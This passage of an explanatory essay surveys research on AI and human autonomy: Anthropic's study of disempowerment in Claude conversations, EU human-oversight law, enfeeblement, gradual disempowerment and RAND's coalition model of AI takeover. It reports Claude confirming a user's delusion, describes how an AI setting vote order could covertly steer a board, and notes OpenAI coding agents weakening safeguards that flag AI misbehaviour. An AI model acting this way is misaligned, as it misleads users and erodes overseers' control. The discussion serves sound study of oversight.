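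Following a system that is usually right can be sensible, even though it means sharing some of its mistakes, but it is hard to know when to stop. Buijsman and colleagues compare AI with an MRI scanner, whose operators learn to recognise signs of failure, such as a patient breathing at the wrong moment. AI systems seldom give such signs, and a wrong answer can look as confident as a right one. People then have no cue to question the system. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a loss of competence, and so of autonomy, because people cannot tell whether their decisions still serve their own goals.

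### What people ask Claude to decide

These experiments concern questions with correct answers. Many personal decisions have none, so researchers need another sign that a person has given up too much autonomy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

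The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition is close to Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts of autonomy, but adds accurate beliefs. It leaves out much of what matters to Raz and Mackenzie, because someone with very few options can still count as empowered within those options. Deferring to AI does not count as disempowerment in itself. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or live by their values.

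Researchers can rarely tell from chat logs what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation might be rated severe for distorted belief if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or for distorted action if the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life.

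Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases were most common for actions, at about one conversation in 113. These include users who regularly hand over significant but isolated decisions, which is closer to what the bookkeeper did. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on education and careers.

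Some users had Claude write entire messages to their partners, sent them, and came back for more. Others had it write their job applications or interview answers. Users generally asked for this help themselves, and Anthropic describes the pattern as "people voluntarily ceding" their agency, "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting". That description fits the users who asked Claude to write for them, but it is less fair to people whose false beliefs Claude confirmed, because they had not agreed to be misinformed.

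In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, though this is partly built into the measure because regret was one of the signs. People who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings, perhaps because they had not discovered the mistake. Ratings like these give companies little reason to discourage dependence if they train assistants to win approval.

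The numbers are rough, because the model's ratings could often differ from a human's. More than 95% fell within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels. The analysis also covered only single conversations with one company's assistant, Claude. It did not track users over time, and it could not show what they did afterwards or what they would have done without Claude. Some users may have regretted a decision without mentioning it, and others may have been content with choices that looked worrying in the log.

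Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, who considers a desire authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Researchers have to ask people to find that out, and Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews for future work. It would also help if outsiders chose the research questions. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often publish studies on questions they chose themselves, and it has let three outside institutions run studies on Claude data in a pilot.

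### Human oversight in European law

European policy relies heavily on human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person monitor, override or stop an AI system. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of its seven requirements was human agency and oversight. The group described several forms of oversight, from being able to intervene in every decision to deciding whether to use the system at all. It accepted that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

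The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

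These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, Article 14 would probably not help the bookkeeper. It would cover an employer's system that rejected her application, but it is unlikely to cover the assistant she chose to write it. In Prunkl's terms, the article is mainly about agency, and it gives control to an overseer rather than to the person the decision affects. The Act deals with authenticity elsewhere, by banning AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulation or deception.

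### Can people do the overseeing?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People often cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting a system's mistakes and overriding only those. Green thinks that, besides leaving errors uncorrected, having a nominal overseer can make a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and the overseer can then be blamed when it fails. He would make public agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted the system.

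Both medical experiments support Green's doubts about people's abilities. So does *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Overseers may also become less capable over time, if the fall in unaided detection among Polish colonoscopists was a loss of skill.

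There is also some evidence that people can catch an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scored the risk to each child. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. The radiologists could also check the suggestions against the scans, so independent information is not always enough.

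Another reply is that Green's criticism applies to poor oversight, some of which better design could fix. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers need the power to change what happens, a good understanding of the situation, control over their own conduct and the right intentions. A clerk with 30 seconds per case and no authority to reverse a decision lacks at least the first two. Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings when a system may be unreliable, a clearer division of work between people and AI, and training that protects skills. Article 14 allows all of this, but it is weakest where it relies on people staying aware of their own bias, since AI misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had been taught to question it.

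Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that because overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, institutions should check them too, for instance by making them justify their decisions and by having more than one person decide. Like Green, he would stop treating one person's presence as a safeguard in itself. An employer could test its own oversight by inserting known errors into the system's output and counting how many the overseers catch, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with the mammograms.

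## Could society become unable to take decisions back from AI?

An employer whose overseers keep missing the hiring software's errors can retrain them, change the software or go back to human recruiters. That works as long as some people still know how to recruit and someone has the authority to make the change. The worry for society as a whole is that AI could take over so many decisions, in so many institutions, that nobody would be able to take them back.

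Decisions can be hard to take back without being lost for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes these cases with two quantities, which are conceptual shorthand rather than measurements. *H* represents, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much meaningful influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability, under given conditions, that they keep meaningful agency or eventually regain it. A society that had left most decisions to AI for ten years but could still reclaim them would have a low *H* and a high *Q*. To have meaningful agency, people need institutions through which they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI, but they do not need to supervise every machine.

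### Forgetting how to cope

Enfeeblement is a society's loss of the ability to manage without machines. The idea is much older than AI. In Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine feeds, clothes and entertains them. Its designers left full directions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault and the bath water begins to stink, people complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, then get used to the problems. Later their beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. When the Machine finally stops, the people who depend on it die, while outcasts survive on the surface.

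Forster saw that written instructions may not preserve a skill, and that people can adapt to a slow decline until it is too late to act. But the disaster in his story happens because the Machine breaks down. If it had kept working, its users would still have been helpless, but they would not have noticed unless they wanted something it did not provide.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why a society might stop passing on its knowledge. Each generation has had to teach the next to keep civilisation working, which Russell estimates has taken about a trillion person-years of learning. Once machines hold that knowledge and can run civilisation themselves, the practical reason to learn it disappears. Russell compares this to a tragedy of the commons, because any one person may sensibly decide that years of study are pointless, but if everyone does, humanity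 loses its autonomy.

Researchers at MIT have built an economic model of a similar problem. People study for their own benefit, but this also adds to a shared stock of knowledge. AI that gives good answers makes studying less worthwhile, so the shared stock shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and the stock of knowledge can have a tipping point. The model assumes that shared knowledge requires human effort. AI can now produce some knowledge itself, including the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. This makes knowledge less likely to vanish, but it does not address Russell's worry that people will no longer hold it.

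Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) suggest in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that competition may also lead organisations to voluntarily give control to AI systems, to keep up with a faster world. People could then become economically irrelevant, find it hard to get back into automated industries and have little reason to learn. Hendrycks and Mazeika list enfeeblement among eight "speculative hazards" that contribute to existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential. Their formula for risk multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability, then divides by the ability to cope. By that formula, enfeeblement would also increase the risk from other hazards, because people would be less able to recover from them.

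In the experiments on students, programmers and doctors, some people did worse without AI after using it, which is relevant to how this process might begin. The experiments cannot show whether a whole society would stop teaching a skill, or whether it could learn the skill again.

### Losing influence without losing skill

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that does not depend on anyone forgetting anything. Their argument has four main steps:

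1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on ideas. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by withholding their labour, consent or participation.
2. AI removes that need by doing the work and much of the thinking more cheaply or better.
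3. Competition rewards those who replace people. A company that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that does not, and a state that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals.
4. Changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which in turn can make further automation easier.

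Society could lose the ability to take decisions back from AI without any AI system seizing power. Each replacement of people by AI can be legal, popular and useful to those who make it, and each system can do exactly what its owner asks, so there may be no obvious moment to object. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may have too little money or leverage to make institutions respond. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible. They think it could even lead to extinction, because people might no longer be able to secure the many resources they need to flourish.

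Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment can happen separately. Accountants and civil servants could keep all their skills but lose their leverage because no employer needs to hire them and no government needs their taxes. Schools could prevent enfeeblement by making everyone practise without AI, but this would not restore that leverage. Conversely, people who own the machines and control the government might forget how anything works, yet keep their influence until the machines failed or gave them bad advice that they could not recognise.

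Oil-rich states offer a rough test of whether governments serve people because they need them, since oil revenue reduces a government's need for taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, which suggests that a state can need its taxpayers less and still serve them, at least if it has strong institutions to begin with. Norway still needs people as workers, officials and soldiers, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed them for almost nothing.

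### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux, of the American policy research organisation RAND, try to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

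Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, which concerns where the power to decide lies. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, meaning the number of members needed to settle a matter. The third is their composition, meaning the mix of humans and AI systems in them.

A made-up example shows how the metrics work. A five-member board decides by majority, so any three members can settle a matter. Five members can form ten different groups of three, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace people on the board.

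| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, the three people can still win any vote, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the two remaining people cannot pass anything without an AI vote, including a motion to remove an AI member. Replacing the third person therefore has a much larger effect than replacing the second, although each step replaces only one person. Minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so someone who tracked only their size would miss the change.

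Such counts leave out how the AI members would vote and whether anyone could remove them. Three AI systems from rival companies might vote against one another, while three copies of one model would probably agree more often than three people. Shareholders or a court might also be able to remove the AI members. The people on the board are stuck only if nobody outside it can or will step in, so it matters whether other institutions are changing in the same way.

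Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose agency. In "human disenfranchisement", fewer people have a role in decisions. If two of the five board members left and nobody replaced them, two people could make a decision instead of three. In "AI enfranchisement", AI systems gain decision-making power, as they do in the table. In "AI agenda control", AI influences which options people get to consider.

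Through agenda control, an AI system can determine the result even if humans hold every vote. Suppose the board must choose between options A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If an AI system sets the order of the votes, and members always vote for the option they prefer, the system can produce any result. To get A, it first puts B against C, which B wins, and then puts B against A. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, so a count of the board's votes would not reveal any loss of human control. An AI system that removed options before the board saw them would be even harder to detect.

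The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. This can happen without AI being in charge. A five-person board that must decide unanimously, for example, also has only one minimal coalition, the whole board. The end state would disempower people only if AI controlled that coalition, and it would be permanent only if people had no way to change the arrangement.

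In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take power back from AI. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but they come from assumptions about AI and society, not from the mathematics of coalitions.

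Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks AI has authority over. Override rates would need careful interpretation, because people may rarely override a system that is usually right. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military operations, and testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making.

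### Objections and replies

People already depend on power grids, banks and specialists that they could not replace, without losing control of society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and more human work to consist of controlling it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could compete with people at almost everything. A power company still depends on engineers, who have leverage because they can strike and vote. If AI continues to need human supervisors, people will keep some of that leverage. But competition rewards companies for replacing supervisors as well as other workers.

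Another reason for doubt is that AI systems cannot legally own companies or vote in elections, so shareholders and citizens could use their legal powers to reverse a change they disliked. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these powers may have little effect in practice. Shareholders who cannot follow what an AI-run company is doing may approve whatever it proposes, and voters may rely on AI to tell them what the government is doing. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics answer worries about the economy by pointing to the state, and worries about the state by pointing to voters, each time assuming that some other institution still works for people. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that every institution would fail. A court or parliament that stayed independent might be enough to repair the others.

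Legal ownership of AI may also keep only the owners in control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one participant imagines people delegating important activities to tools from the top two AI companies. The companies' owners would gain influence as everyone else lost it, so control would remain with humans, but only a minority of them.

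Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a harder objection in a comment on the original paper. Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could make each AI system do what its designers intend, at little extra cost. People could ask such systems whether a proposed change would reduce their influence, and get help to resist it. Greenblatt worries more about a few people using AI to seize power.

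One reply is that it matters whose intentions an AI system follows, since a system that faithfully pursues a company's profits will help the company replace its workers. A warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete, because a company may know that automation weakens people's influence and still be unable to stop without losing to competitors. Russell adds that well-designed machines might refuse to do too much for people, to protect their competence, but that people might insist on the convenience. He therefore thinks the remedy for enfeeblement is cultural, not technical.

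These replies show that warnings may not be enough, but aligned AI could also help companies and governments negotiate agreements to limit automation and check that others keep them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would help people cooperate or mainly intensify competition. Current systems cannot settle this, but they give little reason to assume that AI will protect human control. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

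### What is already happening

The premise that AI can take over human work has the most evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of that rise may come from changes in what researchers delegated rather than from better agents. The figures also cover only delegated tasks, not all research work.

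OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months. This somewhat supports the idea that competition will favour replacing people. But the choice was hypothetical, and interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement. OpenAI also attributed part of a large increase in its safety work to new hires, so it still wants more people for some jobs.

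Even if agents did all of this work, OpenAI would not necessarily have become less responsive to people. The claim that institutions will serve people less once they need people less is still largely a forecast, and the evidence from oil states is mixed. The claim that losses in the economy, culture and the state will reinforce one another until nobody can reverse them is also a forecast. The tests that Moon and Boudreaux recommend could provide some evidence about whether such losses can be reversed. A hospital or government department could suspend an AI system for a week and see whether its staff could still make the decisions. If they could not, the organization would know which skills and procedures to restore while it still had people able to teach them.
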